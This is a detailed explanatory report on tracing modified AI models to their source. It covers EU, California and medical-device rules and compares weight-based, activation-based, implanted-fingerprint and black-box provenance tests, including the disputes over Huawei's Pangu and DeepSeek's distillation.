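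There is still a good case for a compute rule. A company can estimate its compute before it starts, from the model's size and the amount of data, and two companies doing the same sum should get similar answers. A rule based on behaviour would need agreed tests, and a model might pass them but misbehave on a question the tests didn't cover. Testing would also be a burden for hobbyists and small firms, which produce many of the modified models on sites such as Hugging Face. The Commission wants most of them to be able to adapt a model without taking on a provider's paperwork.

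The rule is therefore a defensible way to decide who must write documentation, but it would be a bad way to decide which models need their own entry in an incident record, because nearly all fine-tuned models would share an entry with their parent. Outsiders would also find it difficult to verify whether a model crosses the threshold, since a finished model file doesn't normally record how many tokens its maker used. Modifiers below the threshold may still be liable for harm under other laws, which the guidelines expressly leave unchanged.

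### California leaves the line to developers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the number used to train Alder-8B. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

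The law, as enacted in September 2025, does not define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must instead publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and explain in it how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report. They must follow the framework, and the law prohibits materially false statements about whether they do. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they do not have to publish how they decide which versions qualify.

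Under this approach, a developer's changes to its own model can require a new public report, a case that the Commission's lifecycle rule leaves out. The developer can choose criteria based on the model's behaviour, which the Commission's one-third rule does not measure. But it can also choose lenient criteria, and two developers could treat the same change differently.

The law requires the report to include the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, but not a hash or version identifier. A developer could therefore make several smaller updates under one report, leaving an investigator no public record of when each took effect. The law also defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model using little compute appears not to be covered.

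### Identifiers for medical software

Medical device regulators have had to decide when a software update needs a new identifier. The American rules, in eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013, continuously updated), divide the identifier into two parts. The *device identifier* specifies the version or model and the company that labels it. The *production identifier* can give the batch, serial number or date of manufacture. The definition of a batch includes devices with the same software version.

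A company must assign a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model. The regulations define a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall within limits set by the labeller. As with planned changes under the AI Act, the company sets the limits in advance and has to notice when a product exceeds them. Its discretion is limited, because according to RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook*, a change to any of 12 entries in the official device database requires a new identifier.

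OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2018-5*, a summary of European guidance on software, lists new or modified algorithms, database structures and user interfaces among the changes that can require a new device identifier. The requirement depends on the change's impact, so a company can't avoid it by calling an update minor. Bug fixes and other minor revisions need only a new production identifier. A new trade name requires a new device identifier even if the software is otherwise the same, and so does any change that could cause confusion in tracing the product.

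The two-part identifier avoids having to choose a single rule. Every revision changes the identifier, but only the more important ones make a new product. For Alder-Claims, the first part would change if the insurer retrained the model to assess injuries as well as car damage, and the second would change if the insurer corrected the spelling of a few place names. A recall could then cover the whole product or one faulty revision.

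The American rules also bar a company from reassigning a discontinued device's identifier to a different device. Anyone who relabels a device must give it a new identifier and keep a record of how the new identifier relates to the old one. Under such a rule, the hobbyist could still have renamed the compressed Alder-Claims as claims-mini, but would have had to record where it came from.

Device regulators can enforce this because they deal with identifiable companies that need permission to sell many of their products, whereas the hobbyist needs only an account on a download site. If the hobbyist keeps no record, anyone trying to connect claims-mini with Alder-Claims has to look for evidence in the model itself.

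## Can a modified model be traced to its source from its weights?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of open AI models from China. Their recommendations, listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), include keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. An inspector could easily apply such a rule to a contractor that ran a Chinese model under its original name. If the contractor had fine-tuned and renamed the model, the rule would have little effect unless somebody could recognise the modified model.

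The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) argue that tracing derived models is far harder than locating equipment, because a model can pass from product to product under new names without anyone disclosing its origin. One of their examples is Composer 2, the main model in the Cursor coding tool. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

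Financial records are little help in tracing modified models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid no Chinese model developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that their spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely they use the models. DoorDash reported deploying 25 Chinese model families, but counted only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

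The chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials. Both depend on companies declaring which model they modified. If a company doesn't, an investigator who has the weights of both models can usually tell whether they share an origin, even after heavy fine-tuning. The tests do not show which model came first.

### Why weights keep traces of their origin

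A model starts as a set of random numbers, which training adjusts step by step. Two models that start from different random numbers may end up giving similar answers, but their neurons (small units that each combine several inputs into one number) will do different things. Neuron 500 might respond to place names in one model and to punctuation in the other.

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and normally changes them only a little, so nearly every neuron in Alder-Claims should still do what it did in Alder-8B.

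The simplest way to test whether one model was derived from another is to compute the cosine similarity of their corresponding weights, which is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated lists. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.9986 between Meta's Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on 370 million tokens. The average for models with no common origin was 0.034.

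However, anyone can defeat this comparison without retraining the model. Take a tiny network that receives one number, x, and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. The network then adds the two results:

output = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

| Version | Neuron 1 (in, out) | Neuron 2 (in, out) | Output at x = 4 | Output at x = −4 |
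|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −1, 5 | 24 | 20 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 5 | 2, 3 | 24 | 20 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 4, 1.5 | −1, 5 | 24 | 20 |

All three versions give the same output for every x. But the incoming weights are (2, −1) in the original and (−1, 2) after the swap, and the cosine similarity between them is −0.8. Comparing the weights directly would therefore make the two networks look nearly opposite.

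Real models have far more neurons that can be reordered. One layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons of this general kind, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in that model, its plain similarity to the original fell to 0.04, about the same as for an unrelated model.

One solution is to measure something that reordering and rescaling don't change. In the small network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 6 and −5. The swap changes only the order of these products, and the rescaling doesn't change them at all, since 4 × 1.5 is also 6. Sorting the products before comparing them therefore shows that all three networks match. Another solution is to match each neuron in one model to its counterpart in the other before comparing the models.

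### Testing whether two models are independent

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn the reordering problem into a statistical test. To find out whether claims-mini and Alder-8B have a common origin, the laboratory would do the following:

1. Measure how far apart the two sets of weights are.
2. Shuffle Alder-8B's neurons at random, in a way that leaves its answers the same, and measure the distance again.
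3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled copies.
4. See where the original distance ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original order of Alder-8B's neurons has no special connection with claims-mini. The original distance is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a one in 100 chance of being the smallest. If it is the smallest, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent) is 0.01.

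Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so the paper also has a faster version. It pairs the neurons in a layer of one model with neurons in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether the pairing follows the original order (neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on) and combines the results from all the layers.

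Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. For the 69 pairs with a common origin, the faster test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest positive number the computer could represent normally. Comparisons of Llama-2-7B with four independently trained models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 when the test used the weights directly.

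One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model built from a descendant of Llama 2. It had received a total of 750 billion tokens of training on top of Llama 2's, an increase of 37.5 per cent. That is above the European Commission's one-third threshold, but the test still clearly linked Llemma to Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

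Similar training alone does not appear to produce false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. They compared the models at four stages with four tests. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

These p-values are exact under fairly mild assumptions about how the developer trained one of the models, and nobody has to trust the maker of the other. But a hobbyist who shuffled claims-mini's neurons before uploading it would escape detection, because the pairing would no longer follow the original order.

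Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. In many language models, each neuron in certain layers has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test feeds the same text to both models and pairs up their neurons twice, once using the signals from each set. The two pairings should agree if the models are related, even if someone has shuffled the neurons, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are independent.

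This version still separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 independent ones. It also worked when the researchers replaced one layer of Vicuna with a wider layer trained from scratch to imitate it, a test they repeated for each of the 32 layers. There is no proof that its output is a true p-value, but it behaved like one across the independent pairs.

The second test can also compare models of different sizes. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, or cutting parts out of it. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 28 blocks in the smaller model with each of the 32 in the larger, and could tell which blocks Meta had kept. They also found that the 8,192 neurons kept in the first block came from throughout the original 14,336, not just from the beginning.

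Even a very small p-value shows only that two models are not independent. The tests would give much the same result if claims-mini came from Alder-8B, if Alder-8B came from claims-mini, or if both came from a third model. The laboratory would need other evidence to establish the direction, such as a dated hash or a signed release. Zhu and colleagues also define independence by the random starting weights, so a model distilled from another's answers counts as independent if it was trained from scratch.

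### Fingerprints from the attention weights

A test of independence needs both models at once. The SELF method (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) instead reduces each model to 4,096 numbers, which a register could store and compare later.

It uses the attention layers, which work out how much each earlier piece of text matters to the current one. Each layer has two tables of weights, Q and K, but this calculation depends only on their product, Q × Kᵀ (Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged). Someone could disguise both tables by multiplying Q by another table, C, and Kᵀ by the inverse of C. The disguise cancels out in the product:

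(Q × C) × (C⁻¹ × Kᵀ) = Q × Kᵀ

SELF then computes the singular values of the product. These measure how strongly a table of numbers stretches its input along each of its main directions. Reordering the rows and columns relabels the directions but doesn't change the amount of stretching. The method takes the 256 largest singular values from each of the first eight layers, and 256 similar quantities called eigenvalues. It adds up the differences between two models' values and classifies the models as related if the total is below 24.

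Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to their known descendants and to ten unrelated models. Quantizing Llama2-7B to 4 bits moved it only 0.02 from the original. Its official chat version was 0.8 away, and Llemma, another descendant, was 12.7 away. The most distant descendant, a coding version of Qwen, was at 21.0, while the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5.

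On LeafBench, a public collection of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF was right 99.6 per cent of the time. This figure slightly overstates its accuracy because Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 24 partly for its results on LeafBench, where it gave the best accuracy, but accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for cut-offs from 22 to 26. SELF's main failure, which the other methods shared, was missing a merged model called dot-v2.7 that contains only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

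The choice of layers also strongly affects the result. With the last eight layers instead of the first eight, some unrelated models were closer together than some related ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released small models that it calls distillations of its large model R1. SELF put three of them within 5 of the Qwen or Llama models whose weights DeepSeek had started from. This identified the source of the weights but could not show that R1 had supplied the training answers. The House chairmen accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities by training on their answers, so a weight fingerprint would be of little use for investigating that charge.

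### Comparing what happens inside the models

Other methods run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. REEF feeds both models 200 questions. For each model, it measures how similar the activations for each question are to those for every other question, giving a 200-by-200 table. It then scores how well the two tables agree. Neurons in one model don't have to correspond to neurons in the other, because the method compares relationships between questions.

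REEF is good at detecting related models but may also match unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues tested it on 56 models from seven families, using a cut-off of 0.5 for a match. It matched every related pair, but also all 672 unrelated pairs, whose scores averaged 0.73.

Part of the reason is statistical. When Tang and colleagues applied the same score to two tables of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, they got 0.976. A standard correction reduced this to 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared with each other. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make separate models organise information in similar ways, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

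Zhang and colleagues got rather different results when they compared Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models. The REEF scores were only 0.19 to 0.24 on questions from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions from which Tang and colleagues took their 200. On another dataset, the scores for the same seven models rose to between 0.59 and 0.68. The two teams tested different models, which may explain part of the gap, but a REEF score means little without the scores of unrelated models measured in the same way.

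*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses a narrower signal, which comes from training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Xu and Sheng average a model's activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference, called a refusal vector, is a direction that separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. They average these vectors over the middle layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of the averages.

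For seven base models, quantized versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99, fine-tuned versions between 0.68 and 0.93, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero. Xu and Sheng then tested the method on 76 derived models, including many of the most popular on Hugging Face, and it correctly identified which of six base families each came from.

This task was easier than an investigator's would be, because the correct family was always among the six. The 76 also included no pruned or distilled models. In a separate comparison of Llama-3.1-8B's descendants, a pruned model scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against its relatives, and a distilled one 0.33 to 0.63. Two models with deliberately broken safety training scored about 0.5 against their originals.

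Xu and Sheng suggest treating a score below 0.2 as "unknown", which would still catch all of these. But cosine similarity compares the vectors position by position, so someone who consistently reordered those positions throughout the model would probably reduce the score to near zero.

TrFP, which Tang and colleagues propose as an alternative to REEF, follows a prompt's path through a model. At each layer it records three quantities: how much the layer changed the activations relative to their size, how that differs from the previous layer's change, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering the numbers does not affect them. The method does this for 200 prompts and compares the resulting profiles.

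On the same 56 models, TrFP classified every pair correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. Related pairs averaged 0.89 and unrelated ones 0.25. Llemma scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B. Scores were lower for a merged model against its three parents (0.80 to 0.81) and for a quantized version of the small model Qwen3-1.7B (0.83). These results come from the method's own developers and cover seven families, so they are weak evidence of how often TrFP would be wrong among millions of models.

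### What pruning does to the evidence

Pruning is a hard test because it removes some of the weights that serve as evidence. The Sheared-Llama models are versions of Llama-2-7B that researchers cut down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, then trained further, first on general text and then on chat conversations. The table gives their scores against Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues took their REEF figures from the original REEF paper, while Tang and colleagues measured them again.

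| Model | Plain comparison of weights | REEF (Zhang and colleagues) | REEF (Tang and colleagues) | SELF distance | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Related if* | *0.5 or more* | *0.5 or more* | *0.5 or more* | *below 24* | *0.5 or more* |
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.023 | 0.937 | 0.674 | 23.3 | 0.884 |
| 1.3B, trained further | 0.022 | 0.968 | 0.573 | 16.8 | 0.885 |
| 1.3B, chat version | 0.022 | 0.971 | 0.424 | 16.8 | 0.885 |
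| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.030 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 11.0 | 0.910 |
| 2.7B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.970 | 0.674 | 9.8 | 0.910 |
| 2.7B, chat version | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 11.1 | 1.000 |

The plain comparison fails completely. SELF recognises all six models, but the first only narrowly, and a cut-off of 22 would have missed it. TrFP has the widest margin.

The two columns for REEF differ widely. The 1.3B chat version scored 0.971 in the original work and 0.424 in the repeat, although Tang and colleagues say they used the original settings wherever possible. A court would want the difference explained before it relied on either score.

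The last row is also odd. Training a pruned model on conversations should not make it almost identical to the unpruned original, yet REEF and TrFP give it a nearly perfect score. The weight-based comparisons barely change. This model's activations may have some peculiarity unrelated to its ancestry, so its TrFP score of 1.000 should probably not count as stronger evidence than the 0.910 above it.

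### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that the Chinese company Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Its evidence was a weight fingerprint. For each layer, the group measured how widely the attention weights were spread around their average. It then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models, and reported a correlation of 0.927.

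Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used.

One advantage of HonestAGI's measure is that reordering the weights inside a table doesn't change their spread. But it reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number, so it compares only a few dozen numbers per model. Two short series can easily correlate if they follow the same general trend. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If separately trained models tend to have similar trends from layer to layer, a correlation of 0.927 might be unremarkable.

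Interpreting the number would require the correlations for many pairs of models known to be unrelated but with similar depths and training methods. Without such a baseline, a high similarity can mislead, since REEF gives scores of around 0.7 even for unrelated models.

A test that pairs up individual parts of the models would be more informative. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights inside a larger model with a different design. Zhu and colleagues examined a known case of this kind, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose makers reused only some of Mistral-7B's layers. They identified specific tables of attention weights that the two models probably shared. A match at that level between Pangu and Qwen would be very hard to explain as a general trend.

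Huawei could also have supported its denial by letting an independent examiner see copies of the model saved early in training. If Pangu had started from random numbers, the first copies should show no connection with Qwen. The correlation and the denial are not enough to establish whether Pangu was derived from Qwen.

Outsiders could check HonestAGI's calculation because both companies had published their weights. But the federal contractor in the chairmen's proposal might offer its model only as an online service and refuse to hand over the weights. An inspector would then have to work from the model's answers.

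## Can a model be recognised from its answers alone?

Most commercial AI services, like the repair chain's agent, let outsiders see only the model's replies. Identifying a model from its replies alone is called black-box identification. It depends on finding replies that a derived model still gives and an unrelated model would not. A developer can plant such replies before release. Otherwise, investigators have to look for patterns in the replies that remain after someone modifies the model.

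### Secret prompts with planted replies

An implanted fingerprint is a secret prompt and the reply that the developer has trained the model to give to it. Instructional Fingerprinting (Jiashu Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses an instruction as the secret prompt and trains the model to give the reply through a small add-on to its weights. The laboratory could train Alder-8B to answer a meaningless string with "grey heron lantern", then send that string to any service it suspected of running a copy.

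A dishonest claimant could fake this evidence. They could put odd questions to somebody else's model, write down the replies and later present them as a fingerprint of their own. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem designed a technique called Chain & Hash to prevent this. For Alder-8B, it might work as follows:

1. The laboratory writes ten secret questions and a list of 1,000 possible replies.
2. It hashes each question together with the full set of questions and replies. The resulting value picks that question's reply from the list.
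3. It fine-tunes Alder-8B to give the ten chosen replies.
4. To make a claim, it reveals the questions and the list. Anyone can then repeat the hashes and put the questions to the suspect model.

The laboratory does not choose the replies, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to any one question. The chance of exactly five matches in ten is

252 × (1/1,000)⁵ × (999/1,000)⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³

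where 252 is the number of ways to choose which five questions match. Six or more matches add almost nothing to this, so five or more would happen by chance about 2.5 times in 10¹³.

Requiring only five of the ten replies to match means that a model can still be recognised after fine-tuning has changed some of them. If each reply had a 70 per cent chance of surviving fine-tuning, a modified copy would still give at least five of them 95 per cent of the time, but all ten only 3 per cent of the time.

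The calculation depends on the assumption that each match has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a developer chose replies that many models give to strange questions, and the chance of each match was actually 1 in 10, an unrelated model would reach five matches about once in 600 tests. A cheat could also reorder the list of replies trillions of times until the hashes picked what the suspect model already says. Computers can compute that many hashes, so the developer should deposit a hash of its questions and list with a neutral party before releasing the model.

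### Prompt2Fingerprint

A developer may want to put a different fingerprint in each customer's copy of a model, so that a leaked copy can be traced to that customer. Fine-tuning the model again for each customer would be slow. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the fingerprints.

The generator takes a written description of the fingerprint. In one example, the model should reply "Time Changes Everything" to a long string of mixed Chinese, Japanese, Russian and English characters. The generator converts the description into small changes to the model's weights, which the developer adds to the original. Training a generator for one model took 25 to 120 hours on a single graphics processor, but each new fingerprint then needs only one pass through the generator.

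To check for a fingerprint, Chen and colleagues send the model the secret string 100 times and an ordinary request for a fingerprint message 100 times. They measure how closely each reply resembles the planted reply. They count the fingerprint as present if the two sets of scores differ significantly (p < 0.05).

The researchers tried 300 new fingerprints on each of 15 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. At full precision, at least 96 per cent of the fingerprints worked on every model. After quantization to 8 bits, the lowest success rate for any model was 94.3 per cent. To test fine-tuning, they took ten working fingerprints per model and trained each marked copy on general instructions or medical conversations. Afterwards, 146 of the 150 fingerprints still worked.

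These figures are encouraging, but the test is lenient. It compares two prompts on the same model, so an unmarked model could in principle pass if the strange string and the ordinary request produced different kinds of text. It also doesn't require the exact reply, so the 1 in 1,000 calculation doesn't apply. The hobbyist's 4-bit compression is harsher than anything in the experiment.

The fingerprints may also make models worse at some tasks. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 5.5 points. Average scores rose for most of the models, however, and Chen and colleagues describe the effect on the models' abilities as minor.

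Revealing an implanted fingerprint also weakens it. Once the laboratory has used its secret questions in a public dispute, anyone running a copy can block those questions or train the copy to stop giving the expected replies. And the laboratory can't add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Comparing a model's next word

Inherited fingerprints need no preparation. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same unfinished texts and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way.

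As with REEF scores, the count means little without results for unrelated models. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure the suspect's agreement with a set of control models. They report a link only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the supposed parent than with any of the controls.

The method was tested on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 prompts per model. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the links it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true ones. With more prompts, it found more true links but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up slight similarities between models with no common descent.

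The choice of controls strongly affects how many of the reported links are correct. With only four controls picked at random, 55 per cent of the links were correct on one collection of models and fewer than 10 per cent on a more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, for example, two models for writing code will seem suspiciously close to each other.

Even suitable controls can fail when two developers use similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two research models, Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped. Their developers trained them separately, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection without its duplicates. The two models chose the same next token 79.8 per cent of the time, while a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1.4b agreed with its parent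 77.1 per cent of the time. Agreement with the ten controls ranged from 49 to 65 per cent. The test would therefore wrongly link the two Pythia models, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

### Stemma and shared mistakes

Comparing next tokens can also fail when a service wraps the user's text in hidden instructions or a chat format, because these can change the first word of a reply without changing its meaning. The *Stemma* method (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this by comparing choices instead of wording.

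The researchers use multiple-choice questions. "B" and "The correct answer is B" are different texts but the same choice, so a program can reduce any readable reply to one of four outcomes. The questions for which a model makes a particular choice form what the paper calls a decision region. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries between regions, which may change the model's choice on questions close to a boundary but probably not on questions deep inside a region.

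To build a fingerprint of Alder-8B, the laboratory would do the following:

1. Take 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions.
2. Put each question to Alder-8B four times, moving the options round so that each appears once under each letter. This separates a preference for an answer from a preference for the letter A.
3. Keep only questions where Alder-8B picks the same wrong answer more than half the time, and where that answer is on average at least as probable as its closest rival.
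4. Drop questions where an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake.
5. Rank the rest, favouring firm choices and unusual mistakes, and keep the best 40.

An investigator then asks the suspect model the 40 questions, again in four arrangements. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat Alder-8B's mistakes. Unreadable replies count as mismatches.

Wrong answers are more useful than right ones for recognising a model, because capable models tend to agree on the right ones. The method takes its name from the family trees that scholars draw up for manuscripts, in which an unusual shared variant is better evidence of common descent than a widespread one. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and its official chat version made the same choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions. An unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched on 10, as random guessing would on average. With 40 questions picked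 at random, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven family groups. They fingerprinted the original model and its official chat version in each group, then compared each fingerprint with every other model, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table compares Stemma with the next-token method. The ranking score is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate is the share of related pairs found when at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs produce a false match.

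| Test | Stemma: ranking score | Stemma: detection rate | Next token: ranking score | Next token: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint from the original model | 0.964 | 91.8% | 0.461 | 2.0% |
| Fingerprint from the chat version | 0.970 | 85.7% | 0.722 | 32.7% |
| Both together | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| Both, with no chat format on any model | 0.965 | 89.8% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
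| Both, with changed instructions and settings | 0.995 | 93.5% | 0.570 | 22.6% |

Most of Stemma's advantage comes from how it handles chat formats. Without chat formats, the next-token method ranks the pairs slightly better, although Stemma still finds more related pairs at the strict setting. The last row covers chat models that the researchers told to act as a teacher or as Stephen Hawking, to reason step by step, or to use retrieved documents, among other changes. None of these changes alters the weights, which may be why Stemma's scores are so high.

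The results don't show which kinds of modification Stemma handles best, which anyone running a register that relied on it would need to know. Every group includes fine-tuned, merged and quantized models, and six include a distilled one, but Zhang and colleagues report the results for all kinds together. At the strict setting, Stemma missed 12 of the 98 related pairs. Distilled models also account for 12 of the 98, so Stemma could have missed all the distilled models or a few models of every kind.

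Building a fingerprint takes about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds. The laboratory needs Alder-8B's internal probabilities to choose the questions, but the investigator needs only text from the suspect. A service could defeat the test by retraining its model on MMLU questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest using private question sets to counter it. The repair chain's agent might also refuse to answer exam questions, since its job is to fill in insurance forms.

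### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues have a test for whether a model comes from a particular training run, and it works even when other models were trained on similar data. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in their training than to text from near the start. Developers normally shuffle their training data into a random order, so a model from a separate training run should not reflect that order.

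The laboratory would take passages from Alder-8B's training data and measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. It would subtract the result for an independent model, since some passages are easier to predict than others. It would then check whether the differences correlate with the passages' positions in the training order. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but with hundreds of thousands of passages, even a correlation that small can be far too large to be explained by chance.

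The researchers applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of them. The weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also separates the two Pythia models that the next-token method confused. Pythia-1.4b had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ when tested against its own training order, while the deduplicated model had a p-value of 0.96 against that same order. The results also suggest that the developers published another model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, under the wrong description, because it matched the order of the full collection with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ but did not match the order of the deduplicated data.

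A match here also indicates which model descends from the other, which the tests of independence on weights do not. Claims-mini can carry traces of the order of Alder-8B's training data, but a model that existed before Alder-8B was trained can't.

The main obstacle is that whoever runs the test needs to know the order of the training data. Developers can run the test privately, but they may not want to show outsiders their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

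The test works best with a service that returns token probabilities. If the service returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities by repeating short requests. The researchers estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. That is cheap, but their calculation implies 56 million requests, which the provider would probably notice.

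Researchers have also tried to identify a model from text alone, without sending it any requests. One method looks for phrases that also occur in particular batches of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains copies of the original model on the last part of its data in different orders, then checks whether the text fits the original better than the copies. For a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. With 96 tokens, roughly the length of a short insurance claim, the median was 0.13, which is no real evidence, so the company that received the false collision claim couldn't identify Alder-8B from the form.

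### Detecting distillation

A distilled model, or student, receives only text from its teacher. It may start from a different model from the teacher's and then learn the teacher's style of reasoning.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher by comparing two versions of the student, one from before the suspected distillation and one from after it. They measure each version's loss on answers from several possible teachers. Loss is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

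| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the earlier version | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Loss of the later version | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Improvement | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The student's large improvement on Teacher A's answers suggests that the developer trained it on them. The later version's losses alone would suggest Teacher B, whose answers have the lower loss but were easy to predict from the start.

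Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 small models they had distilled themselves, and it picked the right teacher out of four every time. It also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough for the method to detect the teacher.

Those tests assume that one of the candidates is the teacher. Deciding whether any of them is the teacher is harder, because it requires a cut-off for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. Accuracy was 83 per cent when the researchers set the cut-off using other students of the same teachers, but 61 per cent for a teacher they hadn't used to set it. The full test, which also requires statistical significance on two sets of questions, detected only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

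The method also needs the student's token probabilities, a suitable earlier version and the teacher's written reasoning. With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning. These developers are the most likely to complain of copying, and the method is weakest for their models.

This matters for the House chairmen's accusation that Chinese developers trained on American models' answers. Applied to DeepSeek-R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 near the top, along with a Chinese model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Rawat and colleagues also tested R1 for o1's tendency to use unusual characters and found a gap of 0.94, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 in models they had deliberately distilled from o1. R1's gap is hard to interpret because it is some 13 times as large as in the known cases, and the much older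 DeepSeek model used for comparison may explain part of it. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

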